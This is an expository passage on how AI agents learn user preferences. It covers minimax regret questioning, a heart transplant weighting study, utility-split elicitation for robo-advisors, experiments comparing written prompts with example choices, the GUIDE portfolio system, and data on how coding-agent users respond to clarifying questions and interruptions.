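| C | $400 | $500 (A) | $100 |

The agent should provisionally choose C, because it can't be more than $100 worse than another flight. C's regret reaches $100 only if C is worth $400 and A is worth $500, so the agent should next ask about C or A. A question about B could not lower that maximum. Boutilier, Relu Patrascu and colleagues developed this strategy of asking about the current best option and its strongest rival in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006).

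In the example, the agent can reduce the maximum regret to $40 with one question, by asking whether A is worth more than $410 to the traveller. If it is, the agent switches to A, which can be at most $40 worse than C. If it isn't, the agent keeps C, whose best alternative is now B at $440. Asking about the middle of A's range, $325, would remove more uncertainty about A in the worst case, but if A is worth more than $325, the smallest maximum regret is still $100.

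Minimax regret gives a guarantee without prior probabilities, but it can lead to unnecessary questions because it treats a far-fetched combination of values the same as a likely one. The guarantee fails if the traveller gives a wrong answer, because the agent then rules out the true values.

Both approaches require the user to be available when the decision comes up, because the agent can't tell which questions matter until it knows the options. Boutilier's second claim was that an agent without complete preferences must be able to reach its user. That is still a problem for the delivery robot when its user is in a meeting. Learning the whole utility function in advance would avoid the problem, but it takes more questions.

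### Comparing the results of heart transplant policies

In their 2026 study of rules for allocating donor hearts, Zilberstein and colleagues chose to learn the whole function because the available policies change as medicine and the supply of organs change. An agent that has found a good choice among the current policies may know too little about people's values to choose among later ones. In the extreme case, when only one policy is available, choosing it has zero regret even if nobody has answered a question.

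Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this asks about the means, when people should be saying what they want the system to achieve. They therefore described each option by six results for the whole system:

- the average years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
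- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

Participants saw two options side by side and could choose either one or "too close to call", without having to state a number or think about a lottery. In one comparison, Option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than Option A and gained 0.7 more years of life per heart. But it meant 95 fewer transplants within a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities.

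A choice like this can still reveal numerical weights if utility is a weighted sum. Suppose there are two objectives, each scored from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to 1. If the participant prefers an option that is 0.2 better on survival and 0.3 worse on years of life, then 0.2 times the weight on survival must be at least 0.3 times the weight on years of life, so the weight on survival is at least 0.6. If the next option is 0.1 better on survival and 0.4 worse on years of life, the participant's choice shows whether that weight is above or below 0.8.

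With six objectives, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. For up to 30 questions, the program finds a central point among those that remain and offers two options that would be equally good at that point. The two options differ in the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.

If the weights are still not precise enough, a second phase starts with a grid of millions of hypothetical options and removes those the earlier answers ruled out. The squares of each option's six scores add up to 1, so a participant's favourite option has scores in proportion to their weights. With two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the favourite scores 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights. The program draws a small sample from the grid and asks the participant to sort it by pairwise comparisons. It then works out which other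 options can't be the favourite, often eliminating many without asking about them.

The 26 people who finished needed an average of 39.8 questions, ranging from 17 to 74, to reach the target precision. Answering that many is manageable for someone helping to set national policy, but probably not for someone sending a robot to fetch parts.

Another 22 people quit, after 8.3 questions on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them. That is 46 percent of the 48 people in the two groups, so the average of about 40 questions describes only those who were willing to continue. The researchers had recruited through academic communities, and more than half of those who finished had doctorates. The paper doesn't report why people quit. They may have found the comparisons too difficult or lost interest in an unpaid survey, but a method that needs about 40 answers doesn't work for users who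 stop after eight, whatever their reason.

### How well the weights predicted new choices

After the main questions, each participant answered ten more questions about randomly chosen pairs. Zilberstein and colleagues checked these answers against the weights they had learned. They also reported accuracy with a tolerance, which counts a prediction as correct if, according to the weights, the option the participant chose was worse than the other by no more than the tolerance.

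| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The 80 percent figure is the easiest to interpret, since guessing would get half of those answers right. The figures for higher tolerances look better partly because more answers count as correct. In the comparison above, the average participant's weights make Option B better by about 0.08, so with a tolerance of 0.1, a prediction from those weights would count as correct whichever option the participant chose. Still, the higher figures show that most of the errors were on close calls, where a mistake usually matters less. About two thirds of the wrong predictions in the last column disappear at a tolerance of 0.1.

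The remaining errors may have occurred because participants answered inconsistently, as Hey and Orme's participants did, or because their preferences don't fit a weighted sum. For instance, they might care about travel distance only when survival is already high. The study didn't repeat any questions, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zilberstein and colleagues did look for preferences that a weighted sum would miss. Half of the participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the participants' earlier answers to three language models, which predicted each person's ten later choices. For these 13 people, the weighted sum was right 82.3 percent of the time. The language models were right 64.6 to 73.1 percent of the time without the weights, and at most 79.2 percent with them. The gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent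 is only four answers out of 130, but there is no sign that the explanations added useful information to the weights.

### Whether forty questions improved the policy

The study also offers evidence of how much the answers improved the final decision. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. Years of life gained had the highest average, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28, and none of the other four objectives exceeded 0.12. They then trained a policy to score well by these weights and tested it on historical records from April to December 2019, comparing it with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

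| Policy | Score by the average weights | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 0.308 | 66% |
| Most years of life gained | 0.430 | 92% |
| Trained on the average weights | 0.441 | 95% |
| Best possible with perfect foresight | 0.466 | 100% |

The simple rule uses none of the weights and still achieves most of the improvement over the current policy. A planner who knew only that people care most about years of life could have chosen this rule. By the participants' own standard, precise weights added only about three percentage points.

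Those three points still matter to some patients. Compared with the simple rule, the trained policy raised the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities from 60.8 to 66.2 percent, but gave up about 0.1 years of life per heart. Without the participants' answers, the researchers could not have known that the simple rule would do so well. But the result fits the argument that a rough idea of someone's values is often enough for a good decision, and that later questions tend to add less than earlier ones.

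### Tests on simulated users

Before recruiting anyone, Zilberstein and colleagues compared methods on simulated users, each with six randomly generated weights. With perfectly accurate answers, asking random questions failed to reach the target precision within 250 questions. The cutting method used in their first phase needed up to about 50, and the sorting method on its own needed more than 100 when the target was strict. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone. It also took fewer than minimax regret, though that method was designed for choosing an option and the researchers had adapted it to learn all the weights.

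The 2024 algorithm by Ge and colleagues, which comes close to the theoretical minimum number of questions, did about as well as the combined method until the researchers added random errors to the answers. Its questions form a binary search on one attribute at a time, so a wrong answer can discard the half of the range that contains the true value. With noisy answers, the combined method had 30 percent less error than Ge's algorithm, one of the main reasons Zilberstein and colleagues chose it for the study.

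Even that method lost much of its precision. It was meant to get within 0.05 of the true weights, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights after each is scaled to length 1. At the highest noise level, the researchers report only that the error stayed below 0.35, seven times the target. An agent that stops when it calculates that it is within 0.05 may therefore be much further from the user's true weights.

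These simulated errors were also milder than many human ones. Simulated users made mistakes at random, and could do so only when two options were nearly equal in value. People can misread a table or focus too much on one row, and preference reversals push many people's answers in the same direction. People who finished needed about as many questions on average as the simulations predicted, but the simulations could not predict how many people would leave, since a simulated user answers every question.

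### Finding the widest gap in a utility function

The same limitation applies to a method for learning how much a person values different amounts of money. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) proposes it partly for robo-advisors, which are programs that choose investments for clients. The method assumes that more money is never worse, that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, and that utility can rise no more steeply than a known limit *L*. The agent keeps track of every utility function that fits these assumptions and the client's answers so far. It finds the amount of money at which those functions differ most, and asks a bound query that splits the difference in half.

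In Chen and colleagues' example, *L* is 10. To put it in dollars, suppose that the amounts run from $0, with utility 0, to $10,000, with utility 1. Before any questions, the disagreement is widest at $1,000, which could have a utility anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The first steps for their example client are then:

1. The agent asks whether the client would rather have $1,000 for certain or a 55 percent chance of $10,000. The client takes the $1,000, so its utility is at least 0.55.
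2. The disagreement is still widest at $1,000, where utility could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1. The agent offers a 77.5 percent chance of $10,000 instead, and the client takes the gamble. The utility of $1,000 is therefore between 0.55 and 0.775.
3. The widest disagreement is now at about $1,290, so the agent asks about that amount, with a 78 percent chance of $10,000 as the alternative.

An older method picks the amount at random. If it picked $7,000, the utility could only be between 0.7 and 1, and the client's answer would narrow it down much less. On a graph, the possible utility functions lie between a lowest and a highest curve. The first question about $1,000 removes half of the region between them, while the question about $7,000 would remove a sixth. Chen and colleagues report that in numerical tests their method narrowed down the utility function much faster than two random methods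 and one that cuts the space of possible functions.

They also prove that the agent's estimate eventually converges on the client's true utility function. But for *L* = 10, the proof guarantees that every remaining function is within 0.05 of the true one only after about 10,400 questions. The proof covers the worst case, so the number a client actually faces should be much smaller, but only tests can show how much smaller.

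If the client stops early, the agent can use a utility function halfway between the lowest possible one and the one with the largest area under it. After the first answer in the example, the estimated utility of $1,000 is 0.775, while the true value is about 0.61. The agent could also judge each investment by the least favourable utility function still possible. Chen and colleagues note that this can make the agent too conservative if many functions remain.

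The convergence proof assumes that the client never makes a mistake, and the method has no way to recover from one. If the client in the example had carelessly chosen the gamble in the first question, the agent would have concluded that $1,000 has a utility of at most 0.55 and eliminated the true utility function. Later correct answers could not restore it, and every later estimate of the utility of $1,000 would be too low by at least 0.06.

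This method is also vulnerable to consistent distortions, because every question compares a sure amount with a gamble. A client subject to the certainty effect may answer consistently and still lead the agent to the wrong utility function. Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method avoids this, but it requires the client to name an amount instead of making a choice.

The maximum utility split method also chooses questions by how much they reveal about the utility function, regardless of which investments are available. If every investment would leave the client with at least $5,000, questions about $1,000 and $1,290 may not affect the choice. An agent that calculated the value of each question, or the regret of each investment, would ask mainly about amounts that the investments could pay.

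### Numbers from people who state none

Boutilier's first claim was that people can compare outcomes but have no numerical utilities ready. The participants in the heart study gave only comparisons, and the program still recovered six numerical weights for each of them. It used these weights in its calculations, and the participants never had to see them. That people find comparisons easier is a reason to ask for comparisons, but not a reason to build agents that reason without numbers, since agents that reason with numbers can ask for comparisons too.

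These comparisons, however, differ from the kind Boutilier had in mind. A user might say "I prefer tea when it rains" unprompted, and that preference covers many situations. Choosing between two transplant systems that differ in six ways takes careful thought, and the answer covers only that pair unless the program assumes a weighted sum.

An agent could use both, just as the delivery robot could combine its user's ranking with a single lottery question. If the traveller says at the start that they always prefer comfort to speed, the agent can book Flight A without asking anything. If they say only that they like comfort, the agent can raise the probability it gives to that column of the table and check whether the question is still worth asking.

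## Trials of agents instructed in words

A traveller can tell a language-model agent "I prefer comfort to speed", and the agent will start looking for flights without anyone translating the remark into Boutilier's logic or giving it a weight. Researchers can therefore test with people whether such remarks are enough for an agent to choose much as the person would.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

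Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would not have wanted but did not think to rule out. Their experiment measured how much people leave out when they describe their attitude to risk.

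The 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Two choices were easy, five were hard, and six tested for reversals like the certainty effect. The subjects then wrote a prompt instructing an agent, in their own words, how to make similar choices for them later. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. Each subject's bonus depended on one decision, which could be an agent's or their own, so they had a reason to instruct the agents well.

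Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, different information about each subject and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly. They also fitted a standard expected-utility model to each subject's first 13 choices.

| Basis for the predictions | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two of the subject's easy choices | 68% |
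| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent did fairly well with no information about the subject, partly because most people agree on the easy questions. Giving it the subject's prompt raised its score by 6 percentage points, and giving it the subject's choices raised it by 9. By this measure, the prompts conveyed about two thirds as much useful information as the choices. The 3-point difference is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a decision in 13.

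Even 75 percent may be close to the limit, since Hey and Orme's subjects changed about a quarter of their choices when asked again on another day. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different lotteries.

### What the prompts left out

The prompts Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey most of the information in the choices. The subjects had trouble finding those words, even with their own choices in front of them. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. The subjects used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. An instruction to go for the highest chance of winning, for example, leaves out how much smaller a prize the person would accept for better odds.

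Writing a good prompt from someone's choices is also hard for some models. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it matched only 71 percent of the new choices using prompts it had written, no better than with the subjects' own prompts. With Claude's prompts, it matched 74 percent.

An agent did as well with two of the 13 choices as with a prompt when both came from the hard questions or both came from those that tested for reversals. Answering two questions probably takes no longer than writing 239 characters, so the prompt may not have saved the subjects any effort. But with a prompt, nobody needs to pick informative questions in advance.

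These results fit well with Boutilier's first claim, that people can compare outcomes more easily than supply numbers, because the more informative channel consisted entirely of comparisons. But the lotteries contained amounts and odds, so the choices revealed how strong the subjects' preferences were, unlike the comparisons of single responses that Whitfill and Slocum studied. The expected-utility model turned those choices into a numerical measure of each subject's attitude to risk, and its predictions were as good as the language model's. In the transplant study, too, language models did not outperform a weighted sum.

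Gambles are a hard test for verbal instructions, because most people rarely have to describe how they weigh the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. They may leave out much less when they tell an agent what they like to drink when it rains. The experiment therefore shows that information about risk preferences is lost when people put them into words, but it does not measure how much is lost for everyday tastes.

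Instructions in words also worked better for some subjects than for others. The agent given the choices did better for 46 percent of subjects, the agent given the prompt did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. The agents did about equally well for subjects who showed no reversals like the certainty effect. Each additional reversal, up to four, lowered the score of the agent given the prompt by 4.1 points and that of the agent given the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more reversals have more to describe, such as how they weigh probabilities as well as how they value money.

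Letting users decide whether an agent works from their prompt or their choices would not help much. Ellis and Huang asked the subjects which of the two agents should decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted their choices better, which is not significantly different from guessing. An agent could use both sources, but it would need a way to settle conflicts between them. When the prompt and the choices led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent. The two models could therefore make different decisions for the same user, even with identical information.

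The agent can also ask questions, which spares people the work of deciding what to mention. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reports that in six of ten settings, a model learned real people's preferences better by asking questions than from prompts they had written. When the model asked only yes/no questions, it did better in every setting, although the sample was too small to be sure of this for moral questions. People did not find answering questions more mentally demanding than writing a prompt.

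### Turning a conversation into a utility function

Language models can also talk to the user while a separate program tracks a numerical utility function. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it on choosing investment portfolios. GUIDE treats the value of a portfolio as a weighted sum of its scores on several dimensions, such as risk and diversification. Like other Bayesian elicitation methods, it updates probabilities after every answer, in this case the probabilities of 200 possible sets of weights.

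1. **Start from a survey.** GUIDE sets its initial probabilities using a survey of American investors. If people who own cryptocurrency tend to tolerate more risk, for instance, it expects the same of a new client who owns some.
2. **Find out what matters.** The client describes their aims in their own words. A language model converts each remark into evidence about the weights, so that "I love volatility" counts as a sign of high risk tolerance. It can also propose dimensions that the program does not yet have.
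3. **Ask for more detail.** The program can ask the client to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a rule. It picks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of portfolios the most, with some adjustments, and a language model puts the question into words.
4. **Recommend a portfolio.** GUIDE removes any portfolio that breaks one of the client's strict rules and recommends the one with the highest expected utility among the rest.

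A choice between two portfolios shifts the probabilities gradually. Suppose one set of weights gives portfolio A a utility of 0.8 and portfolio B a utility of 0.4. GUIDE then calculates the probability that the client will choose A as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.8-0.4)/0.5}} \approx 0.69.$$

Under a rival set of weights that reverses the two utilities, the client chooses A with probability 0.31. If the client chooses A, the odds of the first set against the second rise by a factor of about 2.2. A careless answer therefore makes the true weights less probable but doesn't eliminate them, as it would in the maximum utility split method.

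Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, including an aggressive young one and a cautious retiree. Another language model played each investor, whose hidden preferences were a weighted sum of portfolio features. There were 75 portfolios, and each conversation lasted 15 turns. The researchers measured each recommendation's regret (how far it fell short of the best portfolio) and averaged it over 50 runs per investor.

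After one turn, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, two earlier systems. By the fifth turn, GUIDE's average regret had fallen to 0.038, more than 90 percent below that of either system. GUIDE had a smaller advantage over language models that interviewed the investors without its numerical methods. It reached its lowest regret faster than they did for two of the five investors and did about as well for the other three.

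Asking varied types of questions contributed little to the system's low regret at the start. A version that could ask only for choices between portfolios, but kept the survey data and the search for new dimensions, had almost the same regret after one turn (0.279). Versions that lacked the survey data or the search started above 0.44. Through the fifth turn, the full system matched or beat the choice-only version, but its regret then fluctuated while the choice-only version's continued to fall. For the young investor and the retiree in particular, the choice-only version finished with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to late questions that look informative but disturb a model that already fits well.

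These results show that GUIDE can quickly recover preferences that have the form it assumes, but not that clients' preferences have that form, or that clients, unlike many people in the transplant study, would keep answering until the end. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

GUIDE makes Boutilier's kind of remark useful, because clients can state general preferences and strict rules without specifying weights, and the program supplies the numbers.

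### Answers that an agent can use again

An agent that serves the same person for months can use one answer many times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study when such an agent should ask. In their example, asking which seat a traveller likes causes 0.15 of annoyance, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only one booking at a time will never ask. But over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once leaves the traveller 0.05 better off.

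They judge agents by net utility, which adds up the benefit from every task and subtracts the costs of asking and of disclosing personal information:

$$\text{net utility} = \sum_t U(\text{task}_t) - 0.5 \times \text{asking cost} - 0.25 \times \text{disclosure risk}.$$

The main test used 180 simulated users. Each had 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at first, and needed help with ten tasks such as booking hotels, buying gifts and arranging meetings. Each task had a utility between 0 and 1. The agent incurred a penalty for asking a question even if the user refused to answer it.

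| What the agent asks | Questions per user | Total task utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Whatever is worth asking for the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Whatever is worth asking for all later tasks | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Whatever a language model considers most important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Everything it may ask | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
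| The best questions, chosen with full knowledge of the user and the tasks | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Of the agents that lacked hidden information, the one that counted later tasks had the highest net utility. Its lead of 0.091 over the agent that considered only the current task was small and not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.06). The advantage was clearer over a longer period. With 20 tasks, 34 percent of the unknown preferences worth asking about were not worth a question for any single task. The agent that counted later tasks learned 80 percent of these, compared with 5 percent for the agent that considered only the current task. Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, the agent that counted later tasks had a net utility 0.263 higher, a statistically significant difference.

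The agent with full knowledge had the highest net utility, even though it learned only 45 percent of these preferences and asked fewer questions overall. The agent that took later tasks into account therefore still asked too many questions, or asked about the wrong things.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for each question, which Wang and colleagues chose rather than measured. With their penalty, asking everything is much worse than asking nothing. If the penalty were less than about a third as large, asking everything would be better, even with the same penalty for disclosing information. The study supports the logic of counting later uses, but how often an agent should interrupt a real person depends on how much that person minds being interrupted.

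The study also leaves open when an agent should ask. The agent with full knowledge never needed to ask about these reusable preferences before the first task that involved them, but the simulated users were always available to respond. A real user might be unreachable when the flight has to be booked, which would give an agent another reason to ask early.

### How people respond to interruptions

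The best records of real users come from coding agents, which write and run software at a developer's request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as the work went on.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people complete 400 tasks with an agent that uses websites. Participants often left preferences unstated until the agent acted against them. For instance, someone might ask for toothpaste and mention a preferred brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one.

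*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work afterwards in about 46 percent. Many objections reported that something did not work, so not all of them concerned a preference.

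Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, and that on complex tasks the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It also reports that 35 percent of the agent's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer requests for clarification. Their sample consists of early adopters who work on public projects, which may account for some of the difference.

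These users can often be reached, and they supply many of their preferences by correcting what the agent has done, as Susan did when she changed her shirt. Correction works well when mistakes are easy to undo, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. Correction is much less suitable for an agent that buys nonrefundable tickets.

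Even users who are present may not pay attention. Claude Code used to ask for permission before most individual actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. When the agent presented a plan instead, they rejected 39 percent of the plans. An answer that is "yes" 97 percent of the time conveys at most about 0.2 bits of information on average, while an answer to a plan can convey nearly 1 bit. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the share who rejected a clearly dangerous command fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing permission requests with an automatic check by default. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that only about 7 percent of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user.

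How much a question disrupts the user also depends on what the user is doing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on security or a program's overall design. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant offered them 229 unrequested suggestions. The developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that followed a commit (saving a finished piece of work) and dismissed 62 percent of those that appeared mid-task.

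An agent can include the burden of answering a question when it calculates the value of information. Suppose it would guess a developer's wishes wrongly one time in five, and each wrong guess would waste 30 minutes. Asking would save 6 minutes on average, which doesn't justify a 10-minute interruption. But if the agent can wait until the developer finishes the current task, when answering would take only one minute, it should ask.

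An agent that asks only when people want to be consulted has to predict when that is. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would step in, and built an agent that asked only at those moments. Its 16 users rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than earlier participants had rated an agent without this feature. This is encouraging, but most of the people in the two groups were different, and they were not randomly assigned. The predictions were also weak. The best model was right about 85.3 percent of the agent's steps, exactly as often as a rule that always predicts that the user will not step in, although the model did anticipate some interventions.

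### Ten minutes of instructions and no further contact

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each spent less than ten minutes telling an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded with one another in an online market, where they could not consult anyone and the employees could not intervene or approve a deal. The employees later exchanged the actual goods.

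The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from the company that made the agents, which gave each of them $100 to spend, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. The trial therefore shows that brief instructions can be enough for small purchases among willing people, but it provides little evidence about larger decisions.

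One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. The choice suited his taste, but the agent presumably had no information that he owned one. In a CP-net, whether someone already has a snowboard would be a parent of their preference for buying one, and a short interview can easily miss such a condition.

Satisfaction is also an unreliable sign that an agent has done well. Anthropic ran extra versions of the market in which a weaker model represented some participants. The stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. But of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one version and the stronger in another, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. Like Ellis and Huang's subjects, many could not tell which agent served them better.

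The interviews collected both numbers and qualitative instructions, and the numbers had more effect on prices. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively. These agents sold items for about $6 more, but almost entirely because their owners had named higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, the instruction to be aggressive had no significant effect. The participants had no trouble naming a price, which most people know how to do.
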